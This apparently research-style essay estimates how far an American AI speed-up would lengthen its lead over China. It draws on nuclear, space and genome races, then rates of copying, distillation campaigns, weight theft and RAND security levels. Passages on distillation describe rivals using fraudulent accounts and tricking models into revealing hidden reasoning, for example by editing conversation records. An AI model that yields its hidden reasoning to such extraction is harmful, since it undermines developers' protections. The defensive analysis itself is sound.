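The American lead over the Soviet Union in building a hydrogen bomb was nine months if the Soviet Layer Cake counts as one and three years if it doesn't. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) argues for three years, because the Layer Cake was a large boosted fission bomb. Its yield was about 400,000 tons of TNT, less than that of an ordinary fission bomb the United States tested two weeks after its Mike hydrogen bomb test.

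Goncharov writes that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States by 1955 and was ahead in some respects, since it was the first to drop a two-stage bomb from an aircraft. But the United States had already tested a two-stage design that it could readily adapt for aircraft, in the Bravo test on 1 March 1954. By that measure, the United States led by nearly 21 months.

The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 20 months to get from the idea of a two-stage hydrogen bomb to a first test, so the Americans' three-year lead in finding the idea was still three years at the test. The Soviet Union got from the idea to a practical weapon more than a year faster than the Americans, partly because its work on the Layer Cake had already given it the solid fuel it needed. The Americans took three years to get from the idea to Bravo, while the first Soviet two-stage device was already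 a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

### York's world without a crash programme

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He set out the argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and in a book, *The Advisors* (1976).

York thought there was some chance, well below even, that both countries would have avoided or long delayed the weapon. For his main argument, he assumed instead that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it did. The United States would then have started a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one did after Truman's decision, the American two-stage test would have come in April 1956. York thought it might have come as early as September 1955, because the Americans would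 by then have had better computers, more theory, and results from testing a boosted bomb.

In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union tests its own two-stage bomb in November 1955, as it really did. In his "most probable" world, the test slips to 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test Soviet scientists don't learn that a much better design exists and have no fallout to analyse for clues about it.

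| | American two-stage test | Soviet two-stage test | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | 9 months to 3 years |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

York's dates imply a pass-through, though he didn't calculate one. Compared with his most probable world, the crash programme brought the American test forward by about three years and the Soviet test by about two, a pass-through of roughly two-thirds. It lengthened the American lead from about two years to three, but the United States would have been first either way. In the worst plausible world, the pass-through is zero, and the crash programme accounts for the entire American lead and perhaps for which country was first.

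York did not say how likely each of the two worlds was. If every American date in his range was equally likely, the Soviet Union would have had about a two-in-three chance of testing first in the worse world. If that world had a one-in-four chance, holding back would have lowered the United States' overall chance of winning by about 17 percentage points.

York also argued that losing by a few months would not have mattered. Going from a successful test to a large stock of weapons takes several years, and the United States could build bombs faster. It would also have had its fission bombs during that time.

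### Whether York was too optimistic

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did, and would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Because he worked on the Soviet programme, his judgement counts heavily against the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. It counts less against York's two alternative scenarios, which already assume that the Soviet Union goes ahead.

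A more serious objection comes from Hirsch and Mathews, who argue that fallout from the Mike test may have given Soviet scientists the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe told the pair that a competent group could definitely have drawn this conclusion, and that he would expect it to need about three years to build its own bomb. British scientists did learn the key idea from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

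But the Soviet archives count against the fallout theory. In January 1954, more than 14 months after Mike, Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich sketched a two-stage bomb that used hot gas to compress the fuel. They hadn't yet realized that radiation could do it. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) reports Goncharov's evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike.

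The other half of York's explanation is the knowledge that a better design existed. Goncharov agrees that this mattered, but thinks the knowledge came from Bravo, the huge explosion of March 1954. After Bravo, Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans must have a two-stage design, and within weeks they had found the radiation idea. Historians still disagree about how they found it. Scientific American sets out three explanations: that someone remembered a neglected clue in a report Fuchs had supplied in 1948, that a spy passed on a hint in 1954, or that Sakharov worked it out himself. The article favours the third, and objects to the Bravo account because no document shows anyone in the Soviet project comparing Bravo's power with the Layer Cake's.

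If Sakharov did not need American prompting, the Soviet test would have come at about the same time without an American crash programme, and York's worst plausible world would be the likely one. The dates give this view some support. The Soviet laboratory gave up on the cylinder design in December 1953, and Sakharov and Zeldovich drew their two-stage design six weeks before the Bravo test.

York may also have overestimated how quickly the United States would recover. Bethe described the Teller–Ulam design as the result of a series of accidents. One was the choice of a particular device for a 1951 test called George, which the United States had added to its plans in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without the crash programme there might have been no George, and the Americans might have taken longer to find the idea. Teller disagreed. He thought the design was a fairly small change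 to ideas many people had known in 1946. If he was right, either country could have found it soon after it started looking seriously.

A later discovery supports York's argument. He believed that the two countries had started their crash programmes independently at about the same time. If Soviet leaders were instead waiting for Truman to act, American restraint might have delayed even the Layer Cake.

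York's date of 1957 or 1958 for a Soviet test looks too late, because Soviet designers were close to the answer before Bravo. A test in the middle of 1956 seems at least as likely. Without the crash programme, the United States would then have led by a few months, so most of its actual three-year lead would have come from the programme. Racing probably lengthened the American lead by a year or more, and it also brought forward the hydrogen bomb itself. In a 1945 letter to Fermi, quoted in Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*, Teller wrote that scientists could delay the weapon by some years but not prevent it.

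### Sputnik and the Moon landing

Of the races in this group, the race to launch the first satellite is the strongest evidence that hurrying helps. The Soviet Union had planned to launch a heavy scientific satellite first, but it fell behind schedule. The chief Soviet rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, worried that the Americans would launch before him, so he substituted a simple metal sphere with a radio transmitter. This satellite, Sputnik, went up in October 1957. The heavy satellite didn't reach orbit until May 1958, two months after Vanguard 1, which the United States had been preparing since long before Sputnik. If Korolev had kept to his original plan, the Soviet Union might well have come second.

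The United States could have launched the first satellite. In September 1956 an Army rocket flew fast and high enough that, with a live final stage, it could probably have put a small satellite into orbit. But the government had assigned the launch to the Navy's Vanguard project, and the Army team had orders not to try. After Sputnik the government let the Army go ahead, and the Army launched Explorer 1 within four months. The two sides were so close that a modest change in effort could have changed which one launched first.

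The Moon race began as a response to Soviet successes in space. In April 1961, after Yuri Gagarin's flight, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised the White House that the Soviet Union would probably win a race to any goal that existing rockets could reach. A Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet ones, so both countries would be starting almost from scratch. President Kennedy chose the landing partly for that reason. A more distant goal helps the side that is behind because it has more time to catch up.

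For three years the United States had little competition in the race to land people on the Moon. The Soviet leadership approved a crewed landing programme only in August 1964, partly in response to the American programme, Apollo. By 1966 NASA was spending more than 4% of the federal budget. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights between February 1969 and November 1972, and the Soviet programme ended without a crewed landing.

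Given those dates, Apollo could have landed more than three years later and still been first. The Soviet Union might have tried harder if the Americans had not landed by the end of 1969. Even so, much of the extra American speed seems to have changed the date of the landing rather than the winner. Without Apollo, it might have been decades before either country landed people on the Moon.

### The human genome

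The public Human Genome Project, an international effort led by the United States, began in 1990 and aimed to finish sequencing the human genome in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of laboratory equipment announced a private company, soon named Celera, that aimed to finish by 2001.

The public project's leaders responded that autumn by moving the finishing date to 2003 and promising a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's date up again, to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003. Celera's entry therefore brought the public draft forward by about 18 months from the first revised plan. Celera would have been years ahead if the public laboratories had kept to their original timetable, so their decision to speed up turned a likely defeat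 into a tie.

Some of that acceleration would have happened without a race, because a much faster sequencing machine came onto the market at the same time. Celera's parent company made the machine and also sold it to the public laboratories, which sped up Celera's rival. The public project posted its data on the internet within a day, and Celera used the data in its own draft, but the public scientists couldn't use Celera's. Scientists on the public side later argued that Celera's method would not have worked nearly as well without their data.

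### How far these cases apply to AI

There are only a handful of these races, and people remember them because they ended in something spectacular. A list of famous races will overstate how often there was something to win, because contests that came to nothing are easy to miss. For example, the United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, and in 1958 a trade magazine wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one. President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. Neither side ever had such an aircraft in service, so there was nothing to gain by being first.

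Governments paid for nuclear weapons and the Moon rockets, and if Truman had decided against the American hydrogen bomb, it would have stopped being a priority. AI companies have customers and investors, and would keep developing their models even without a policy of racing. A government's decision to race therefore speeds up AI less than it sped up nuclear weapons. The race to sequence the human genome is closer to AI in this respect, because one side was a company.

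Copying the atomic bomb was slow because it required uranium mines and reactors. Soviet scientists had a description of the American plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it, and still needed four years to test their own. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it, so a rival can probably take more of a leader's work in AI than in the nuclear cases.

York's reassurance about losing by a few months is also weaker for AI, because it rested on the years between a successful test and a large arsenal. A company can run a new model on thousands of machines within days, so if there is a capability at which a short lead matters, the leader could use it at once. But there is no agreed event in AI that is as easy to recognise as an explosion or a landing. Even for the hydrogen bomb, historians looking at the same tests have estimated the American lead at anywhere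 from zero to three years.

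## How fast rivals copy advances at the frontier

A rival can benefit from the leader's speed without working harder by copying the leader's advances. Copying here does not include stealing a finished model's weights. Since late 2024, Chinese developers have matched several American advances in about three to nine months. If that delay is mostly the time it takes to copy, Chinese developers also reach advanced AI sooner when American developers speed up, and the American lead in months stays the same.

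### Five ways an advance spreads

An advance can spread through published methods, the knowledge that it works, staff who change employers, open-weight models, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

| Route | What the follower gets | How soon | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | The recipe | On publication | Chips, data and engineers |
| Knowing that something works | A direction and some confidence | On announcement | The method, and everything above |
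| Staff who change employer | Unwritten know-how | Weeks to a year | Chips, data and the rest of a team |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | On release | Chips to run it, and a way to make a better one |
| Distillation through a paid service | Examples of the model's work | Days to start collecting, longer to train | Chips and a good model to train |

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later. American companies have since become more guarded. OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, partly because of competition. Chinese developers now publish more, so ideas also flow from the follower to the leader. After DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025, researchers at Berkeley reproduced a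 simple version of it within days, for about $30, in a small model that played a number game.

In older industries, rivals took years to copy advances. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long American firms took to cite one another's work and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology.

Just knowing that something works helps a rival decide where to look. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company hid the reasoning but showed that the model's accuracy kept rising with more training by trial and error and with more time to reason. Rivals still had to find a method that worked. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes two that failed, one that graded each step of the reasoning and one that searched through possible answers as a chess program does.

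Hiring a rival's staff is one way to get know-how that is never published. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observes that the people most likely to have the specialised knowledge an engineer needs often work for a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed. By September 2026 it had a model that ranked above Kimi K3, according to ABC News, though Meta had also spent tens of billions of dollars on chips.

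Copying advances by hiring a rival's staff works best between companies in the same place. California doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, whereas Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind made some staff in Britain wait up to a year before doing so.

Open-weight models give rivals a complete product, but they currently do little to spread American advances to China because the leading American companies keep their best weights private. A company that downloads a model also doesn't get the data or methods it would need to build the next one.

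Transferring a skill by distillation can take much less computing power than learning it afresh. DeepSeek trained a small open-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1 model. The distilled model scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that learned by trial and error, as R1 had, scored 47%. The distilled model was still worse than R1, which scored 79.8%.

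Distillers most want the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first solved 80.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't stop it.

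### What imitation costs in other industries

The best-known figures on imitation come from the economist Edwin Mansfield, whose *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a 1981 study of 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, lawful imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long from the start of research to the first sale. Competitors had already copied 34 products, and for the other 14 the study relied on the innovating firms' estimates.

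Imitation times and costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation took either less than 40% of the original time or longer than the original. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as innovating, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents didn't disclose. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

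In a separate survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

Suppose a firm needs 36 months to develop a product. A rival hears of the project after 15 months and then takes 70% as long as the firm, about 25 months. The rival finishes in month 40, four months behind. If the firm had needed only 24 months, the rival would have finished in month 32, eight months behind. Cutting the leader's time by 12 months therefore saves the rival a little over eight, a pass-through of 0.7.

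That calculation combines averages from two samples and assumes that news takes just as long to leak when the leader hurries. It still shows how a follower can get most of the benefit of the leader's speed-up without trying any harder. Mansfield's imitators also had to set up factories and production lines. An AI developer can serve a new model from data centres it already has, so copying should be faster in AI unless the follower is short of chips.

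### How long recent advances took to match

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched o1 four months later with R1. The table lists this pair and some later ones. It uses scores on Epoch's index when no single event marks the advance.

| Advance | First achievement | First Chinese match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 4 months |
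| Gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 4 months |
| Score of 150 on Epoch's index | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8½ months |
| Score of 158 on Epoch's index | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Under 3 months |
| Chaining software vulnerabilities into attacks | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not matched by Kimi K3 | Over 2 months |

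The length of each delay depends on the starting date. R1 performed about as well as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released six and a half weeks earlier. But *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that OpenAI had already announced a much stronger model, o3, so DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's second-best model. The paper also cites Amodei's view that R1 was what one should expect from ordinary catch-up.

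The delay is longer if counted from the start of secret work. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later became o1. That gives OpenAI a head start of at least 14 months over R1, most of which DeepSeek made up in the four months after o1 became public.

The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because the Olympiad problems and their solutions had been public for four months when DeepSeek released its model. Well-known cases like these also overrepresent quick matches, because few people write about an advance that nobody has matched yet, and the time rivals will take to match it can't yet be measured.

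Companies sometimes match a rival's product quickly without copying it. Google launched Deep Research, an assistant that searches the web and writes reports, on 11 December 2024, and OpenAI launched a product with the same name less than eight weeks later. OpenAI was probably already working on its version when Google's came out. Companies with similar models and chips tend to have the same ideas at about the same time.

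A better test of whether followers are copying is whether they keep up when the leader speeds up. Epoch found in late 2025 that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If Chinese companies had kept working at their old pace without learning from American ones, their delay would have grown. Instead, it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and has mostly been in the same range since. This could be because Chinese companies' speed depends on that of American ones, or because both countries sped up independently, for example by investing more in chips. But much of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced and Chinese companies then adopted.

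### What the companies say about distillation

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation soon after R1 appeared, though Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI published no evidence. When the R1 paper appeared in Nature in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages and would have learned from any AI-written text on them.

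In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

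Anthropic said it compared internet addresses and payment methods and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It said data attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as it is released.

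MiniMax's campaign accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, and DeepSeek's for only about 150,000. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its small models, so Claude can't have been a main source of DeepSeek's abilities at that point, unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic.

The numbers grew quickly after that. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's September figures cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages give a fairer comparison than totals (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

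| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

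The American government has made the same accusation. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. In September three security agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies and said the activity had begun by late 2024.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation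 is common, and Anthropic uses it on its own models, but that doesn't rebut the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to do it.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how much timing matters. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who put the gap at 15 days and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in that time. Five weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but long enough to collect examples and use them in the last stages of training. Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models for months. Shen also quotes other experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds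 copyright in a model's outputs.

In September, OpenAI also named Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that tricked its models into revealing their hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence. OpenAI first saw the campaign in the first week of July, and K3 came out on 16 July, so the campaign can have contributed very little to K3.

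These accounts make it likely that several Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs on a large scale, but they don't establish how many months this saved them. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on what companies extract from American models. It also campaigns for export controls on chips, and the claim helps it explain why Chinese models have improved so much despite those controls. As EconoTimes points out, none of the published figures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

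Better evidence of how much distillation helps Chinese developers may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. For example, new customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation to draw out hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has closed some accounts within two hours of an attack. If distillation had been saving Chinese developers several months, their next models should fall further behind. The test will be imperfect, because a shortage of chips could also slow them, and distillers may move to American models with weaker protection.

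### Falling training costs

Better chips and better methods keep reducing the cost of training a model of a given quality, which helps even a follower that copies nobody's outputs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of this. More developers can afford to reach a given level (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new level first, and the others get there once the cost has fallen far enough.

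How long rivals take to copy an advance depends on how fast the compute needed to match it falls. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei estimated a fourfold fall each year, which means halving every six months.

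If the leader has R times the follower's compute and the compute needed to match an advance halves every h months, the follower waits h × log₂R months. With an eight-month halving time, a follower with 40% of the leader's compute waits about 11 months, and one with a tenth waits about 27. Amodei's figure implies a halving time of about six months, which shortens the waits to about eight and 20 months. They would be shorter still if the follower was also buying more chips.

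These waits are mostly longer than Chinese developers have taken to catch up. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 within six months with about an eleventh of the compute. Six months of general progress should have only about halved the compute needed. The remaining factor of five or six could reflect distillation, Moonshot's own ideas or errors in Epoch's rough estimate of GPT-5's compute.

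The follower may also benefit less from new methods than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured improvement since 2012 came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. A country short of chips gains less from copying such methods.

The formula implies that faster progress in shared methods shortens the lead of a developer that relies on its chips. If research cuts the compute needed for training twice as fast and everyone learns the methods, h falls from eight months to four, and a 2.5-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about five months instead of 11.

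### How copying limits the lead

A follower that both copies and does its own research arrives by whichever route is faster. Suppose side A would reach advanced AI in month 36, side B would get there on its own in month 42, and B can copy any advance nine months after A makes it. Copying would get B there in month 45, so B arrives in month 42 through its own research.

| Months A saves | A arrives | B would arrive alone | B would arrive by copying | A's lead |
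|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 42 | 45 | 6 |
| 3 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 9 |
| 6 | 30 | 42 | 39 | 9 |
| 12 | 24 | 42 | 33 | 9 |

The first three months that A saves all go into its lead. After that, B does better by copying, so each further month A saves brings both dates forward by a month. The pass-through rises from zero to one, and A's lead can't exceed the nine months B needs to copy. If A saves a year, advanced AI arrives a year sooner, but A's lead grows by only three months.

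So an average pass-through can mislead. If A saves six months and B saves three, the average is 0.5, but the last three months A saved added nothing to its lead. Only the pass-through on the next month saved matters when deciding whether to speed up further.

If the delays since 2024 mostly reflect copying, the United States is already near this limit, because its lead of about six months is close to the average time Chinese developers have taken to match an advance. If Chinese developers would have been six months behind even without copying, the United States may not be close to the limit, and an American speed-up would still lengthen the lead. The delay stayed steady while progress sped up, which favours the copying explanation, though not decisively.

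When everyone is moving faster, each month contains more progress, so a lead of the same number of months may also become a larger gap in capability. The larger gap doesn't change which side reaches advanced AI first.

### Secrecy, chips and overtaking

The longer rivals take to copy an advance, the larger the lead can be, and secrecy is the most direct way to delay copying. A rival can't distil a model that it can't use, so if a company keeps its best model to itself for three extra months, rivals start distilling it three months later. But Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* expresses doubt that anyone could keep a real breakthrough secret for years.

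Secrecy also costs companies revenue they need to pay for chips, because a model that nobody outside can use earns nothing from customers. Protecting a model that is already on sale can cost revenue too. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A company in a close contest with other American companies has good reason to release its models early, even if that helps China.

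A shortage of chips slows every kind of copying. A follower that knows how a model was made still needs chips to train its own, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. A leader that moves ahead by spending ten times as much on training is therefore harder to copy than one that finds a cheaper method. Strange Loop Canon notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called access to chips his biggest obstacle.

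If China advanced only by copying the United States, the United States would be certain to reach advanced AI first however slowly it moved, so racing would not raise its chance. To overtake, China needs at least one important advance of its own. Copying makes such an advance more dangerous to the United States because it keeps China close enough that gaining a few months could put it ahead.

Chinese developers also make advances of their own. DeepSeek published methods that American researchers hurried to reproduce, and some of the experts Shen quotes credit K3 with technical innovations. Strange Loop Canon says that China leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and warns against assuming that it will always be a fast follower in AI, staying close behind by reproducing others' advances.

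A fair guess for the pass-through from copying alone is 0.4 to 0.8 for American advances that are in products on sale. Mansfield's averages imply 0.7, and York's history of the hydrogen bomb implies about two-thirds. The lower end allows for China's shortage of chips and for better defences against distillation. The figure could be close to zero for advances that a company keeps internal until someone reaches advanced AI.

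With a lead of six months and a spread of four and a half months, the United States would raise its chance of arriving first from 79% to 94% by saving six months, if China copied nothing. The chance would rise to 89% with a pass-through of 0.4 and to 83% with a pass-through of 0.8.

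## What the theft of a trained model does to a lead

A rival that steals the leader's weights doesn't have to train its own model, as it would if it had only copied an advance. It has the leader's current model as soon as it can load the file onto enough chips, so a rival that was six months behind would then be roughly level.

Theft alone can't make a rival first, because the leader has to build a model before anyone can steal it. If a rival steals the first advanced AI, the leader has still arrived first, though its lead may last only days. Stealing an earlier model does change the odds, because both sides then start the remaining work from almost the same point.

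### What a thief gets and what it still lacks

Stealing a trained model saves the thief most of its cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

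A country that steals a trained model still needs chips to run it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more AI chips. A government could easily find 64 chips, but it would need far more to run thousands of copies. A country with 40% of America's compute could run at most about 40% as many copies of a stolen model as America could.

To build the next model, the thief also needs training data, training code and people who know how to use them. The stolen model can help by writing code and producing examples for distillation, and the thief can use it without the limits that a company places on its customers. But a thief that was behind because it had fewer chips will probably start to fall behind again.

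The theft of a trained model does the most damage near the end of the race, when the leader has little time to rebuild its lead. Suppose the theft lets the thief catch up completely, and the thief then works at four-fifths of the leader's pace. If the leader has a year of work left, the thief needs 15 months and finishes three months later. If the leader has four months left, the thief needs five and finishes one month later.

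Stealing the leader's model can't save a rival much more than the time it was behind, so the further a side pulls ahead, the more it can lose in a single theft. China is about six months behind on present estimates, and the nearest American competitor a few weeks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which could be true if a country years behind steals them and has the chips to use them.

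### Stolen research secrets

A thief can also take the methods used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one model that works immediately. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of their own later models much more useful.

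A stolen method, like a published one, still takes chips, data and engineers to apply. Its value also depends on how soon others discover it or find something better, which may take weeks or years.

Stealing a method has the same effect on a lead as copying the method very quickly. Suppose a rival normally needs three months to work out the method behind an advance and six more to build and train a model. Stealing the method would save it three months, while stealing the trained model's weights would save it all nine.

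Secrets are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few closely watched machines. But an important idea may fit into a few sentences, and many employees may need it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. They mainly propose dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything, which makes it harder for researchers to work together. Protecting secrets is therefore likely to slow a company down more than protecting weights.

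### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, and skilled groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
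| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Operations that such an agency can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that matter most to those states |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is the first that guards against theft by a company's own staff, and SL5 is the level needed against a powerful government determined to get a particular model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

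RAND consulted more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a better guide to a company's aims than to its chance of success.

### Where the leading companies stand

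Outside estimates from 2025 put most leading companies at or just below SL3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company had reached SL3. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-leader of a task force on SL5, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps working on parts of SL4. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and said that companies don't publish their security levels.

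Anthropic's own account from 2026 is similar. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that document, the company designs its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and says no other frontier developer can either. That roughly corresponds to SL3, but with weaker protection against insiders. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, though it has some interest in saying that its competitors are no better.

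thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic, in its 2026 policy, recommends security level 4 (SL4) for developers generally, including protection against their own chief executives.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less when the American think tank IFP reviewed their published plans. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have tightened their plans since.

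By most estimates, reaching SL5 would take years. Thiergart's task force wanted American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by about 2028, although Thiergart thought they might need it sooner. IFP proposed a two-to-three-year government programme, with tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for data centres, but companies still have to build centres that meet them.

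In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put less effort into the corresponding physical security. Its main goal for hardening its systems has a target date of July 2027, but it thinks its AI could automate the work of large teams of AI researchers as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the most important stretch of the race will begin before the company has finished improving its defences.

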